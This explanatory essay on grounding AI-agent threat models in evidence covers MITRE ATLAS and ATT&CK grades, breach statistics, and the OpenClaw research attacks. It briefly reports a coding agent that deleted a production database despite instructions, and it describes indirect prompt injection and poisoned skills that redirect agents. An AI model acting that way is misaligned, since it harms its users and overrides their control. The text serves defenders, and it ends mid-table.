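# Grounding threat models for AI agents in observed attacker behavior

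## What does it mean to ground an AI agent's threat model in evidence?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, reading data and using credentials. A chatbot stops after answering a question, while an agent asked to arrange a meeting may search a calendar, write to four people, read their replies and book a room, often without anyone approving each step. A threat model states what someone wants to protect in a system, who might attack it, what those attackers want and can do, and which entry points they could use. An entry point is where an attacker first gains influence over the system, and this stage is called initial access in security taxonomies. Engineers write threat models before they choose defenses because money spent on stopping the wrong attacker is mostly wasted.

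An agent that handles email for the owner of a small accounting firm might read incoming mail, look things up in the firm's files, draft replies and send the routine ones. To do this, it holds a token, a credential that opens the mailbox and the files just as the owner's password would. The risk comes from a combination of three things: anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model, the model can't reliably separate the owner's instructions from instructions in a stranger's message, and the tools carry out the model's output with the owner's authority. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of publicly disclosed agent failures, traces those failures to the same combination of model behavior, credentials, tool access, untrusted content and delegated authority.

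### The parts of a threat model

For the accounting firm, the list of things to protect might start with clients' tax records, the power to send mail in the owner's name, and the password-reset messages that arrive in the inbox. The threat model also has to describe the attacker. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives the four headings that research on machine learning security usually uses for this: goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Suppose the attacker is a fraudster whose goal is to get a client to pay an invoice into the wrong account. The fraudster knows the firm's address and can guess which agent product it uses. The fraudster can send mail but cannot see the model, its settings or the drafts it writes. The strategy is to hide an instruction to the agent in an ordinary-looking invoice.

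Each of those entries is a factual claim that could be wrong. Fraudsters may never have bothered to write to agents, because writing to people still works, or they may skip the invoice and steal the token. Grounding a threat model in evidence means asking, for each entry, what observations support it and what sort of system they come from.

Engineers working on ordinary computer systems already do some of this. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains widely used catalogs of attacker behavior, which it sorts into tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of reaching it. *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, a guide from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes a process that begins with the questions "What are we working on?" and "What could go wrong?" The team diagrams how data flows through its system, marks the parts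 whose loss would defeat the system's purpose, and brainstorms attacks on them. Some of the team's ideas come from techniques that attackers have already used against the same kind of platform.

Prompt injection, a common attack on agents, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types the text to the agent, as a visitor might with a shop's customer-service agent, and indirect if the model reads it in a page, email or file, such as the fraudster's invoice. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalog of attacks on AI systems, also lists a triggered form, in which the planted text takes effect only when a user's action or an event in the victim's environment triggers it.

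Agents also gain new abilities from add-ons. A tool server is a program that offers an agent extra actions, such as looking up a company in a public register, and it usually communicates through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, for one kind of task. Both allow supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or add-ons they install and trust. Kumar and colleagues use the term when a skill, plugin, MCP server, software package, model, dataset, registry or update is hostile, compromised or tampered with. For example, if the accountant installs a tool server that reads scanned receipts, an attacker could use a later update to secretly copy every receipt without ever emailing the firm.

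### Grades of evidence

Attacks that have only worked in a laboratory and attacks that have caused real harm both deserve attention, but not in equal measure. In September 2025, MITRE graded each technique in ATLAS to mark this difference. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is *feasible* if research has shown that it works, *demonstrated* if it has been effective in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by friendly testers) or on a realistic AI system, and *realized* if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter based on these grades as a way for defenders to tell emerging threats from mature ones.

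The scale leaves out a good deal of what defenders run into, namely attacks by real adversaries that failed, or whose outcome nobody knows. It helps to add a step for these, the attempt in the wild. The same hypothetical attack on the accountant's agent could sit at any of four levels:

- Feasible: a student builds a toy email agent and shows that a sentence planted in a test message makes it forward another message.
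- Demonstrated: testers whom a software company has hired do the same to its commercial email agent, in a test account with the normal settings switched on.
- Attempted in the wild: a mail provider finds hidden instructions to agents in thousands of invoices from a criminal group. Nobody can tell whether any agent obeyed.
- Realized: an accountant's agent obeys one of them, forwards a password-reset message, and the group gets into a client's account.

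Higher grades on the list provide more evidence about attackers' choices, but not necessarily about how often an attack happens. Estimating frequency requires a denominator, the number of systems or uses exposed, which a grade doesn't include. One documented use by one criminal group is enough for an attack to be graded "realized". Counting publications doesn't show how common an attack is either. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of malicious attacks on agents, separates attacks seen in the wild from sandbox demonstrations and theoretical descriptions, and warns that its frequencies reflect the literature reviewed, not real-world prevalence.

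The two main sources use the word "realized" differently. MITRE applies it to techniques, while Kumar and colleagues apply it to events, and their registry records "realized harm" only when a real party suffered a real consequence. A technique can therefore be realized without any realized harm. For example, MITRE marks acquiring public AI artifacts as realized, which means finding and downloading models, datasets or configuration files that someone has left in public view. A threat actor who does this is preparing for something, but the download itself injures no one. Realized harm can also occur without an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The registry counts this as realized harm, but it involved no attacker's technique that could be graded.

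Researchers can cause realized harm as well. In a 2026 research demonstration listed in the registry, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. Kumar and colleagues count it as realized because those users were real, though the researchers hardly fit MITRE's sense of threat actors. In another case, a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the email. The paper describing it called it a "real-world" exploit, but the registry lists it as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer.

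### Where the demand for evidence came from

The complaint that AI security research studies the wrong attackers is older than AI agents. Through the 2010s, thousands of papers showed how to fool machine-learning models with adversarial examples, inputs altered to cause model errors while still looking normal to a person. Many of the methods use gradients to calculate how each small change in the input would shift the model's output, then make the changes that shift it most. Companies that ran such models in production tended not to worry about these attacks. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that a criminal business would spend more on engineering a tool that could produce varied attacks with no obvious fingerprints than on this optimization.

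In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese and five co-authors from two universities, Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence tried to show the size of the gap. They presented three case studies and a literature review.

The first case was Facebook's defense against spam, which had four layers. The system checked whether an action came from a script, then whether the account had obtained its access legitimately, then whether the account behaved like a spammer, and only then checked the content. Papers on evading spam filters typically assume a single model that classifies each post as "block" or "allow", but the deep-learning models that researchers like to attack sat mostly in Facebook's last layer. A blocked attacker typically could not tell which layer had blocked them, which makes the trial and error of many published attacks hard to carry out.

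For the second case, the team looked for adversarial examples in real use. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined data from a security company's commercial phishing detector, which compared logos and page images. In July 2022 the detector had marked as uncertain 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most-targeted domains. Two team members went through 4,600 of these, stopping once they had found 100 that might conceivably be adversarial examples, and then studied those 100 closely. The methods mostly took little effort. Phishers had altered company names in 25 pages, blurred logos in 23, used cropping in 20, and left out the company name in 16. They had used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

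Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they could not prove how any single page was made without asking the attacker. They also drew their sample from pages the detector had classified with low confidence. A page that evaded the detector completely would presumably have been classified as harmless and left out, so the sample may lean toward clumsier attacks. It is decent evidence that simple tricks were common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones were absent.

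The third case was a 2021 competition to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors. Four teams managed all 70 evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The first team was two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky, who finished on day 42 after deliberately waiting to see how others did. The third was a single person who took 12 days. The fourth automated its queries and probably spent little human effort. A real criminal might well prefer the third or fourth approach, even though both took more queries than the first and researchers often use the number of queries to measure how demanding an attack is.

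The literature review covered all 88 relevant papers published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% ran their evaluations on images, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five experimented on a real machine-learning system, and 27% did not mention economics. The review called for threat models that cover the whole system instead of the model alone, and that weigh the attacker's and defender's costs, including human effort. Its closing joke, that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients but nobody can prove it yet, is a fair statement of the evidence.

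While that study looked mainly at attackers and researchers, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) looked at the targets. Between April and July 2023, a 43-question survey asked 271 people who built or ran AI systems what outsiders could access. The paper compared their answers with the assumptions behind six much-studied attacks, including poisoning (tampering with training data), evasion (disguising an input) and model stealing (copying a model by querying it).

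All six attacks were possible somewhere in the sample, but the papers often assumed attackers had more access than respondents' systems gave them. About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs but reach nothing else, and a quarter (25.1%) gave them no access at all. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey, 13 assumed an attacker who could alter 10 to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 11% of respondents drew that share of their data from public sources, the questionnaire's closest measure of how much data an outsider could alter. Evasion attacks that need the model's internal parameters fitted 4.1% of the systems, and dropping that requirement raised the figure to 34.6%. Eight of eleven evasion attacks that work without those parameters needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range, while most allowed few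 or no queries or set no limit.

By the same figures, an evasion attack needing fewer than 100 queries could still reach between 28.8% and 44.4% of the models. The attacks that matter most in practice may be the ones that need few queries. The answers were also self-reported, skewed toward Europe and North America, and covered only the access that practitioners knew about, so Grosse and colleagues allow that real exposure may be higher. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) draws on both lines of work to conclude more bluntly that mathematical attacks may fail under operating conditions, and that an ordinary cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical, provided the attacker has access.

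Both studies predate today's agents. Apruzzese and his co-authors examined classifiers, systems that sort inputs into categories, and Grosse's team did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. Their percentages therefore should not be applied to agents. The generous assumption about access looked doubtful for a company's private classifier, but it holds for the accountant's email agent, whose job includes reading what strangers send.

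Research on agents has shifted toward attackers with little or no access to the model. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that, of 77 papers that state the attacker's access, 51.9% assume only the ability to query the model and another 27.3% assume no access to it. The typical attacker in this literature is an outsider without privileges who works through channels the agent already reads. This attacker is more believable than one who can rewrite a fifth of the training data, but is still largely assumed. The survey suggests that such attacks may be popular partly because they are convenient to study.

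### The case for assuming a capable attacker

Security designers have traditionally planned for capable attackers whether or not anyone has observed them yet. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. His argument grew into a broader habit of assuming that an attacker understands the system and will find its weakest point. This habit makes sense because a system may stay in use for years, while the record covers only past attacks that somebody noticed. Attackers also adapt, so a trick that nobody bothers with today may become worthwhile once the easier ones stop working.

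Apruzzese and colleagues accept much of this. They grant that researchers can reasonably study attackers with perfect knowledge, and that nobody can rule out powerful adversaries turning to these models later. They also cite work by Song and Mittal on attacks that extract private information from models, in which attackers with limited knowledge did nearly as well as those with full knowledge. If that holds more widely, assuming a strong attacker is less unrealistic than it looks. Their objection concerns companies, which have to pay for each security evaluation and defense and so reasonably start with the common threats.

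The two approaches often lead the accounting firm to the same defenses. Making the agent ask before it sends anything to a new address takes the owner a few seconds a day and helps against both clever and lazy fraudsters. Checking the code of every add-on after every update would take far more time, so the owner might reasonably ask first whether anyone has actually attacked a firm through an add-on.

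## What do the records of ordinary intrusions say about how attackers work?

Companies have been investigating break-ins for decades, and the accounting firm's owner can learn a good deal from the results without considering agents. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogs the methods intruders have used. Verizon's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) counts how often they used each way in. Both mostly concern office networks of laptops, servers and user accounts, which agents also run on.

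### How MITRE builds ATT&CK

ATT&CK began as a working list for FMX, a MITRE research project. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project looked at whether data from computers on a company network could reveal intruders already inside. The people playing the attackers and the people building the detectors needed the same names for the same actions.

MITRE now publishes the list as a matrix, with a column for each tactic and the techniques underneath. A technique can appear in several columns. Logging in with someone's real account, for example, can get an attacker into a network and also help them stay there unnoticed. Many techniques have sub-techniques, such as phishing with an attachment and phishing with a link. MITRE also keeps pages on groups, which are sets of intrusions that analysts attribute to the same people, and on campaigns, which are intrusions over a limited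 period with a common aim. Each page lists the techniques the group or campaign used and cites the public reports behind each entry.

According to its *Contribute* page, MITRE requires anyone proposing a new ATT&CK technique to supply references showing that real adversaries have used it, and to explain how it differs from existing entries. MITRE rejects hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and methods that only red teams have used. It also favors common behavior with clear public reporting, and warns that it cannot add everything people suggest. A technique could therefore be missing from ATT&CK because nobody has used it, because no victim has published an account of it, or because MITRE thinks an existing entry covers it.

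Version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK came out on October 13, 2026. Its main matrix, Enterprise, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and MITRE links them to 178 groups and 57 campaigns. That is five more techniques and four more sub-techniques than the Enterprise matrix had in April, in version 19. Smaller matrices cover phones and industrial control systems.

MITRE describes some of the new entries as "AI-focused and AI-enabled". They include Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection, according to *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study guide to the catalog. The guide also marks a technique called Anti-Automation Evasion as new, though the name alone doesn't establish that it involves AI. Version 19 had already added Query Public AI Services and Generate Content, which the security company SCYTHE takes as a sign that attackers were using AI tools in real operations.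 Version 20 also added a campaign page for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Anthropic has used ATT&CK to classify what people did with accounts it banned for misuse.

By MITRE's rule, the two prompt-injection entries mean that real adversaries have tried prompt injection in at least one documented operation. Like a "realized" grade in ATLAS, they don't show how often adversaries try it. MITRE put both entries under Execution, the tactic of getting the attacker's commands to run, instead of under Initial Access, so someone coding an attack on the accountant's email agent would have to record separately how the injected text reached the agent.

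### One intrusion in two coding schemes

Verizon's report uses a different scheme, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS). A VERIS record describes one incident under four headings: who acted (the actor), what they did (the action), what they did it to (the asset), and how that harmed the asset (the attribute). Actors are external, internal or business partners. Actions fall into seven categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. Attributes are confidentiality, integrity and availability. A record can also include the victim's industry and size, the amount of data lost, the timeline and how the victim found out.

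Most of the records behind the DBIR are confidential, but anyone can download and count the records in the VERIS Community Database (VCDB). Verizon's researchers and volunteers build it by reading news reports, company notices and regulators' lists, and coding each incident in VERIS.

Suppose that the accounting firm, before it had an agent, suffered the following intrusion. The table codes it in both schemes.

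| What happened | ATT&CK | VERIS |
|---|---|---|
| An email leads the bookkeeper to a fake login page, where she types her password | Reconnaissance: Phishing for Information | Action: social (phishing, by email). Asset: a person. Attribute: integrity, because the email changed her behavior |
| A criminal logs in to the firm's remote desktop with it | Initial Access: Valid Accounts | Action: hacking (use of stolen credentials) |
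| The criminal browses the file server | Discovery: File and Directory Discovery | Usually nothing |
| The criminal copies and compresses 3,000 clients' tax records | Collection: Data from Network Shared Drive, Archive Collected Data | Asset: file server |
| The criminal uploads the records to an online storage service | Exfiltration: Exfiltration Over Web Service | Attribute: confidentiality (3,000 people's data) |
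| Six weeks later, a client complains about a false tax refund claim | Nothing | Discovery: by a customer, after weeks |

The ATT&CK column is more useful to someone building defenses. It breaks the attack into steps, each of which is a chance to catch the criminal, such as by raising an alarm when an account suddenly compresses thousands of files. But it leaves out the size of the firm, the 3,000 clients and the six weeks. A full VERIS record has fields for all three, but it leaves out most of the steps in the middle of the attack.

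VERIS is also better for counting because each incident gets its own record. ATT&CK links a group to a technique in the same way whether the group used it once or in a hundred break-ins, so counting links shows how widely analysts have reported a technique rather than how often attackers use it. Neither scheme records the other firms that received the same email and deleted it, so neither can be used to calculate a success rate.

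### How intruders got in during 2025

The 2026 DBIR covers incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) reports a sample of more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. Verizon counts an event as an incident if it compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and as a breach only if an unauthorized person definitely obtained data.

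In 31% of breaches, the intruder first got in by exploiting a software vulnerability. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that exploitation has overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Credential abuse accounted for 13% of breaches, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Exploitation's share was 20% a year earlier, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports.

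*M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, covers investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. It gives the size of its evidence as more than 500,000 hours of work, which is hard to compare with a count of breaches, but its breakdown by industry allows an estimate of the number of investigations. One industry accounts for 0.2% of them, which is possible only if there were at least 400, and a total of 412 would produce every percentage in the chart. The shares below apply to the investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the intruder got in.

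| Way in | Share | What Mandiant counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% | Use of a software flaw listed in the public CVE register |
| Voice phishing | 11% | Talking someone into giving access, usually by phone |
| Prior compromise | 10% | Using a foothold that a different attacker had established |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | Logging in with passwords from leaks, malware or criminal markets |
| Web compromise | 8% | Malicious ads, manipulated search results and hacked websites |
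| Email phishing | 6% | Deceptive emails |
| Insider threat | 6% | Abuse of access by employees or contractors |
| Third-party compromise | 5% | Entering through another organization's accounts or systems |
| Other | 13% | Includes software supply-chain attacks and password guessing |

The gap between voice phishing and prior compromise is only a handful of cases out of about 400 investigations, so it means little. Exploits lead by much more. The flaws Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, business software that companies often run on internet-facing servers. At least four groups of attackers probably used the SAP flaw before a fix existed, and Google tracked six more using it afterwards. Email phishing fell from 22% of investigations in 2022 to 6%.

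The figures for exploits, 31% and 32%, are close, but the two organizations' rankings differed in earlier years. Exploits have led Mandiant's list for six years in a row, while Verizon put credentials first until this year. The two organizations were presumably looking at different victims.

The Verizon and Mandiant reports also measure different things. eSecurity Planet reports a third-party share of 48% for Verizon's DBIR, against Mandiant's 5%. Mandiant assigns each intrusion one way in, while Verizon counts any third-party involvement. Since the DBIR's 2024 edition, that has included flaws in a supplier's software, so one breach can count both as exploitation and as a third-party breach. Because categories can overlap in this way, the 62% of breaches with a human contribution can't be added to the 31% either.

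The same intrusion can fall into different categories depending on what evidence remains. Mandiant would probably class the invented intrusion as email phishing, because it began with a phishing email and Mandiant's definition of social engineering includes tricking people into supplying credentials. But if the bookkeeper had deleted the email and forgotten about it, the first sign of trouble would have been a login with a valid password, which Mandiant typically classes as stolen credentials. The "prior compromise" category gives even less information about the original method, because the first attacker might have got in by any route before handing over access. Mandiant found that the handover sometimes took less than 30 seconds.

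### Which intrusions go missing

What the public learns about breaches depends largely on disclosure laws. In the United States, hospitals and health insurers must report breaches affecting 500 or more people to the federal health department, which posts them online. A manufacturer whose designs are stolen may never have to tell anyone. A public collection like VCDB will therefore contain more incidents at hospitals than at manufacturers even if criminals attack both equally. European law requires companies to report many breaches to a regulator, but the regulator generally doesn't publish the reports, so they add less to public datasets than they could.

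Private datasets depend on what customers and partners contribute. Verizon combines its own data with records from incident responders, law enforcement and industry, and the mix seems to change. The 2024 edition of its report covered 30,458 incidents, of which 10,626, or about a third, were confirmed breaches, according to Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024). In the 2026 edition, about 70% were. A change in what contributors sent Verizon seems a likelier explanation than criminals becoming twice as successful in two years. The same change may also explain part of the fall in stolen credentials, which featured in nearly 38% of breaches in the 2024 edition.

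Mandiant's investigations start when an organization calls it in. High-tech companies made up 17% of its 2025 cases, followed by finance (14.6%), business and professional services (13.3%) and healthcare (11.9%). A twelve-person accounting firm is unlikely to hire Mandiant, and the attackers who target small firms may well differ from those Mandiant investigates.

Quiet intruders are probably more common than they appear in these records, which include only intrusions that someone eventually detected. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 52% of organizations found the intrusion themselves, 34% heard from an outsider, such as the police, and 14% learned of it from the attackers, usually through a ransom note. Extortionists have to tell the victim about the attack, whereas spies benefit from staying hidden. The median intruder was present for 14 days before detection, but the median was 122 days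 for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under false identities.

Some techniques also leave less evidence than others. Malware is a file that an investigator can find and study, whereas a login with the right password looks like an employee starting work. Mandiant's percentages leave out cases where investigators could not identify how the attacker got in. If stealthier methods are overrepresented among those cases, the reported share of exploits is too high. ATT&CK omits more, because a technique must be publicly reported as well as leave evidence. An investigator bound by a confidentiality agreement may know about a technique that never appears there.

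### What carries over to agents

An agent needs a server, software packages, and accounts or tokens to work. Attackers already know how to attack all of these. If the accounting firm hosts its agent on an internet-facing server with a known flaw, exploiting the server may be easier than writing a message that tricks the model. A criminal who steals the agent's token can read the mailbox without involving the agent.

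One of Mandiant's 2025 cases comes close to this. In the first half of the year, attackers it calls UNC6040 phoned employees and persuaded them to hand over credentials and to authorize a doctored version of a legitimate business application, which could then reach the organization's data. People give agents access to their mailboxes and files in much the same way, so a caller could also ask the accountant to approve a fake agent. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that voice phishing was the most common way into cloud systems, at 23% of compromises. It also describes attackers collecting long-lived OAuth tokens, which let one application use an account in another without asking for the password each time. Many agents rely on such tokens.

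Attackers' goals probably carry over to agents too. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations and of attempts to make money in 30%, and the stolen data often included credentials that could get the attacker further into the network. The accountant's agent can reach client records and password-reset messages, so it would interest the same attackers for the same reasons. If the criminal in the invented intrusion entered through the agent, the later steps would hardly change, because the criminal would still have to get the tax records out of the firm.

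The percentages are much harder to apply to agents. An exploit began 32% of Mandiant's identified cases, but those cases involved organizations with servers, employees and telephones, so the figure can't be used to estimate what share of attacks on agents will begin that way. Neither dataset records how many victims ran agents. The data are also old by the standards of the field. Verizon's stop in October 2025, and the company points out that they predate the latest advances in AI models. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches became the direct result of AI, but that judgment mainly concerns attackers using AI, so defenders can learn little from it about attacks on agents.

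Prompt injection fits these records badly because it can happen without most of what investigators look for. If hidden text in an invoice makes an accountant's agent forward a tax file, there may be no malware, stolen password or suspicious login, because the agent used its own token to do something it had permission to do. Mandiant counts an intrusion as an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE number, and a model's general tendency to follow instructions in a document usually doesn't get one. Investigators might file the case under "other", or under email phishing even though no person was fooled.

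The attack on the agent might also never become a case. Email servers and remote desktops have kept logs for decades, and investigators know how to read them. To recognize an attack on an agent, they would need both the text the agent read and the actions it took afterwards. If the firm saved only the actions, investigators would see the owner's mail assistant forwarding a file, which it does every day, and they might miss the attack.

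## How do AI threat catalogs decide what to list, and how much of it has been seen in use?

A security consultant advising the accounting firm on its email agent will probably start with a threat catalog, a published list of attacks or risks for AI systems. MITRE modeled one such catalog, ATLAS, on ATT&CK, which accepts a technique only if real adversaries have used it. ATLAS also draws on "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups, according to a MITRE fact sheet, so it can include a technique before any real adversary has used it.

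### What ATLAS contains and who writes it

Like ATT&CK, ATLAS sorts techniques and sub-techniques under tactics. It also has case studies, which break individual attacks into techniques, and mitigations, which are suggested defenses. The July 2026 data from MITRE (2026) have 16 tactics, 14 of which have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the target model to practice on.

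ATLAS has tactics for command and control (sending orders to systems the attacker already holds) and lateral movement (spreading from one system to others). MITRE created the first in April 2024 and the second in October 2025, according to its data. Some commentary from 2026 is therefore out of date in saying that ATLAS has neither.

The catalog has grown quickly. By MITRE's count, it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of the May 2026 release, lists 101 techniques. EC-Council, a training and certification body, reports 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, along with 57 case studies and 35 mitigations.

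Some of that growth came from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. It worked with MITRE on a set of agent techniques for the September 2025 release. They include planting false information in an agent's memory, finding passwords in its configuration, learning which events trigger it, and sending data out through its own tools. An attacker might use the first to make the accountant's agent "remember" the wrong bank details for a client. Zenity had already collected attacks of this kind in its own matrix, based on its research and "insights from other published work". So these techniques came mostly from research, and few were accompanied by a known case of criminal use.

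MITRE also takes contributions through its Center for Threat-Informed Defense. Sixteen organizations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and HCA Healthcare, took part in the latest phase of the center's Secure AI project. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with helping to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and with moving ATLAS to monthly releases. It makes sense to include security vendors because they spend more time than almost anyone looking for such attacks, though they also have an interest in a long list because they sell the defenses.

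ATLAS's maturity grades are more useful for judging the evidence behind each entry than Zenity's description of ATLAS in 2026, which says it has moved from a research-oriented framework to a practical resource for security teams. Zenity may be right about how people use ATLAS, but that doesn't change the evidence.

### How much of it attackers have used

The table counts the grades of the 119 techniques and sub-techniques numbered AML.T0000 to AML.T0074 in the July 2026 release. Most of the techniques MITRE wrote specifically for agents have higher numbers, so the proportions may differ for them.

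| Grade | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Realized | 51 | Logging in with someone's account, direct prompt injection, poisoned agent tools |
| Demonstrated | 53 | Indirect prompt injection, getting an agent to use its tools for the attacker |
| Feasible | 15 | Reconstructing training data from a model's answers, running up an agent's costs |

MITRE thus has evidence of real use for 43% of these entries. ATT&CK's admission rule would keep out the other 68.

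Many of the realized entries are also techniques used in ordinary break-ins. MITRE labels each entry with the platforms it applies to, and 32 of the 119 have only the label "Enterprise". These include phishing, exploiting a public-facing application and logging in with a valid account. Attackers have used 17 of those 32 (53%), compared with 34 of the remaining 87 (39%). The gap isn't huge, but it is in the direction we would expect from the intrusion records. Only six of the 119 apply to agents alone. MITRE grades two of them as realized, three as demonstrated and one as feasible, and both realized ones involve poisoned tools.

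MITRE's grade for a technique can be too low. It graded indirect prompt injection "demonstrated" in July 2026, yet ATT&CK, which has a stricter rule for listing techniques, added it in October. New evidence may have appeared in between, or the two catalogs' editors may have judged the same evidence differently. MITRE also grades deepfake-assisted phishing "feasible", the lowest level, although the entry cites several real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. This may be because MITRE defines "realized" in terms of incidents that target an AI system, and these fraudsters targeted people.

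MITRE labels each of its case studies an "exercise" or an "incident". Of the twelve numbered AML.CS0025 to AML.CS0036, eight are exercises by researchers and four are incidents. Three of the exercises used indirect prompt injection, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google Bard and the Slack AI assistant. In the Copilot exercise, Zenity's researchers sent an email in August 2024 that led Copilot to answer a question about a company's bank details with the attacker's account, and to present the answer as if it came from a trustworthy document.

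None of the four incidents involved prompt injection or an agent. In one, criminals used stolen credentials to access cloud-hosted language models and resell that access. The researchers who found the scheme thought it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. In another, someone uploaded models containing malware to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

The other two incidents show that ATLAS doesn't require evidence of a successful attack to use the label. One is a real but failed attempt to evade a phishing detector, studied by Apruzzese and colleagues. Phishing pages with altered logos got past the part of the detector that compares images, but other parts caught them. The other is ProKYC, a deepfake tool sold to criminals for beating identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. MITRE describes how a buyer could use the tool, but not any particular theft. The "incident" label in ATLAS is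 therefore better evidence that criminals are interested in a method than that the method works for them.

### OpenClaw as a test case

On February 9, 2026, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act across a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. The investigation covered four cases from the previous 15 days.

- January 25: a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected services and, by chatting with the agent, gain full control of the container it ran in, which is a partly sealed-off area of the computer.
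- January 26: researchers put a poisoned skill on ClawdHub, a site for sharing OpenClaw skills, to prove that such an attack could work. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads in an hour, but connects the figure to flaws in the site's interface that made the skill look trustworthy. It may not mean that 4,000 people installed it.
- February 1: a researcher reported a flaw that let a malicious link take over the user's computer after one click, by changing the agent's settings.
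- February 3: researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent run a script. The script left lasting instructions behind, through which an attacker could keep sending commands.

All four attacks were the work of researchers. MITRE mapped the steps of each attack to ATLAS and graphed the paths. The most common techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing its configuration. MITRE suggests that defenders can look at these techniques to prioritize "the most likely vulnerabilities" and use maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood". In MITRE's announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) goes further, describing the common techniques as chokepoints "that adversaries rely on".

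That follows only if researchers choose roughly the same attacks as criminals. Sometimes they do, but their incentives differ. A researcher gets credit for a new and striking attack, while a criminal who can log in with a stolen password has no reason to invent one. Researchers also stop once they have shown that an attack works, so their attacks can't show which later steps are worth a criminal's time.

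Four cases is also a very small number. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks on OpenClaw, a technique that appeared in three of the four could be used in anywhere from about 19% to 99% of those attacks, at 95% confidence. But the cases were published findings about one product in ten days, not a random sample, and the researchers may well have been reading each other's posts.

Maturity has another weakness as a measure of likelihood, because a technique can be graded "realized" after a single real use against a different system. MITRE found that the techniques in its OpenClaw investigation had all been either demonstrated or realized elsewhere. For example, it graded the compromise of AI software through the supply chain as realized, a category that includes OpenClaw's skills. But the evidence ATLAS cites for that technique includes the December 2022 compromise of a component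 of PyTorch, a library for building AI models. The owner of an OpenClaw agent can learn very little from that attack about how often people will upload malicious skills.

The investigation provides better evidence about where to put defenses. Tool use was common in the four cases partly because an agent can do little damage without its tools, and criminals face the same constraint whichever attacks they prefer. If the accountant's agent has to ask before sending a file to a new address, that check can stop an attack that starts with a hidden instruction in an invoice, a poisoned skill, or a method no one has published yet. How often a technique appears in research attacks can therefore help identify a good place for such a check, but it doesn't show how likely any attack is.

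Some evidence also supports the forecast. Publishing a working attack makes it easier to copy, and criminals have used malicious OpenClaw skills. The hundreds of open control panels were also real targets, although that number doesn't measure how many were attacked. MITRE was trying to warn users of a fast-growing product within days, and four research findings were a reasonable basis for a warning but a poor basis for calling anything the "likeliest".

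### OWASP's ten categories

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its list of common web security flaws, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025. The list groups risks into broad categories, while ATLAS describes steps in an attack. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | What it could mean for the accounting firm |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text in an invoice gives the agent a new task |
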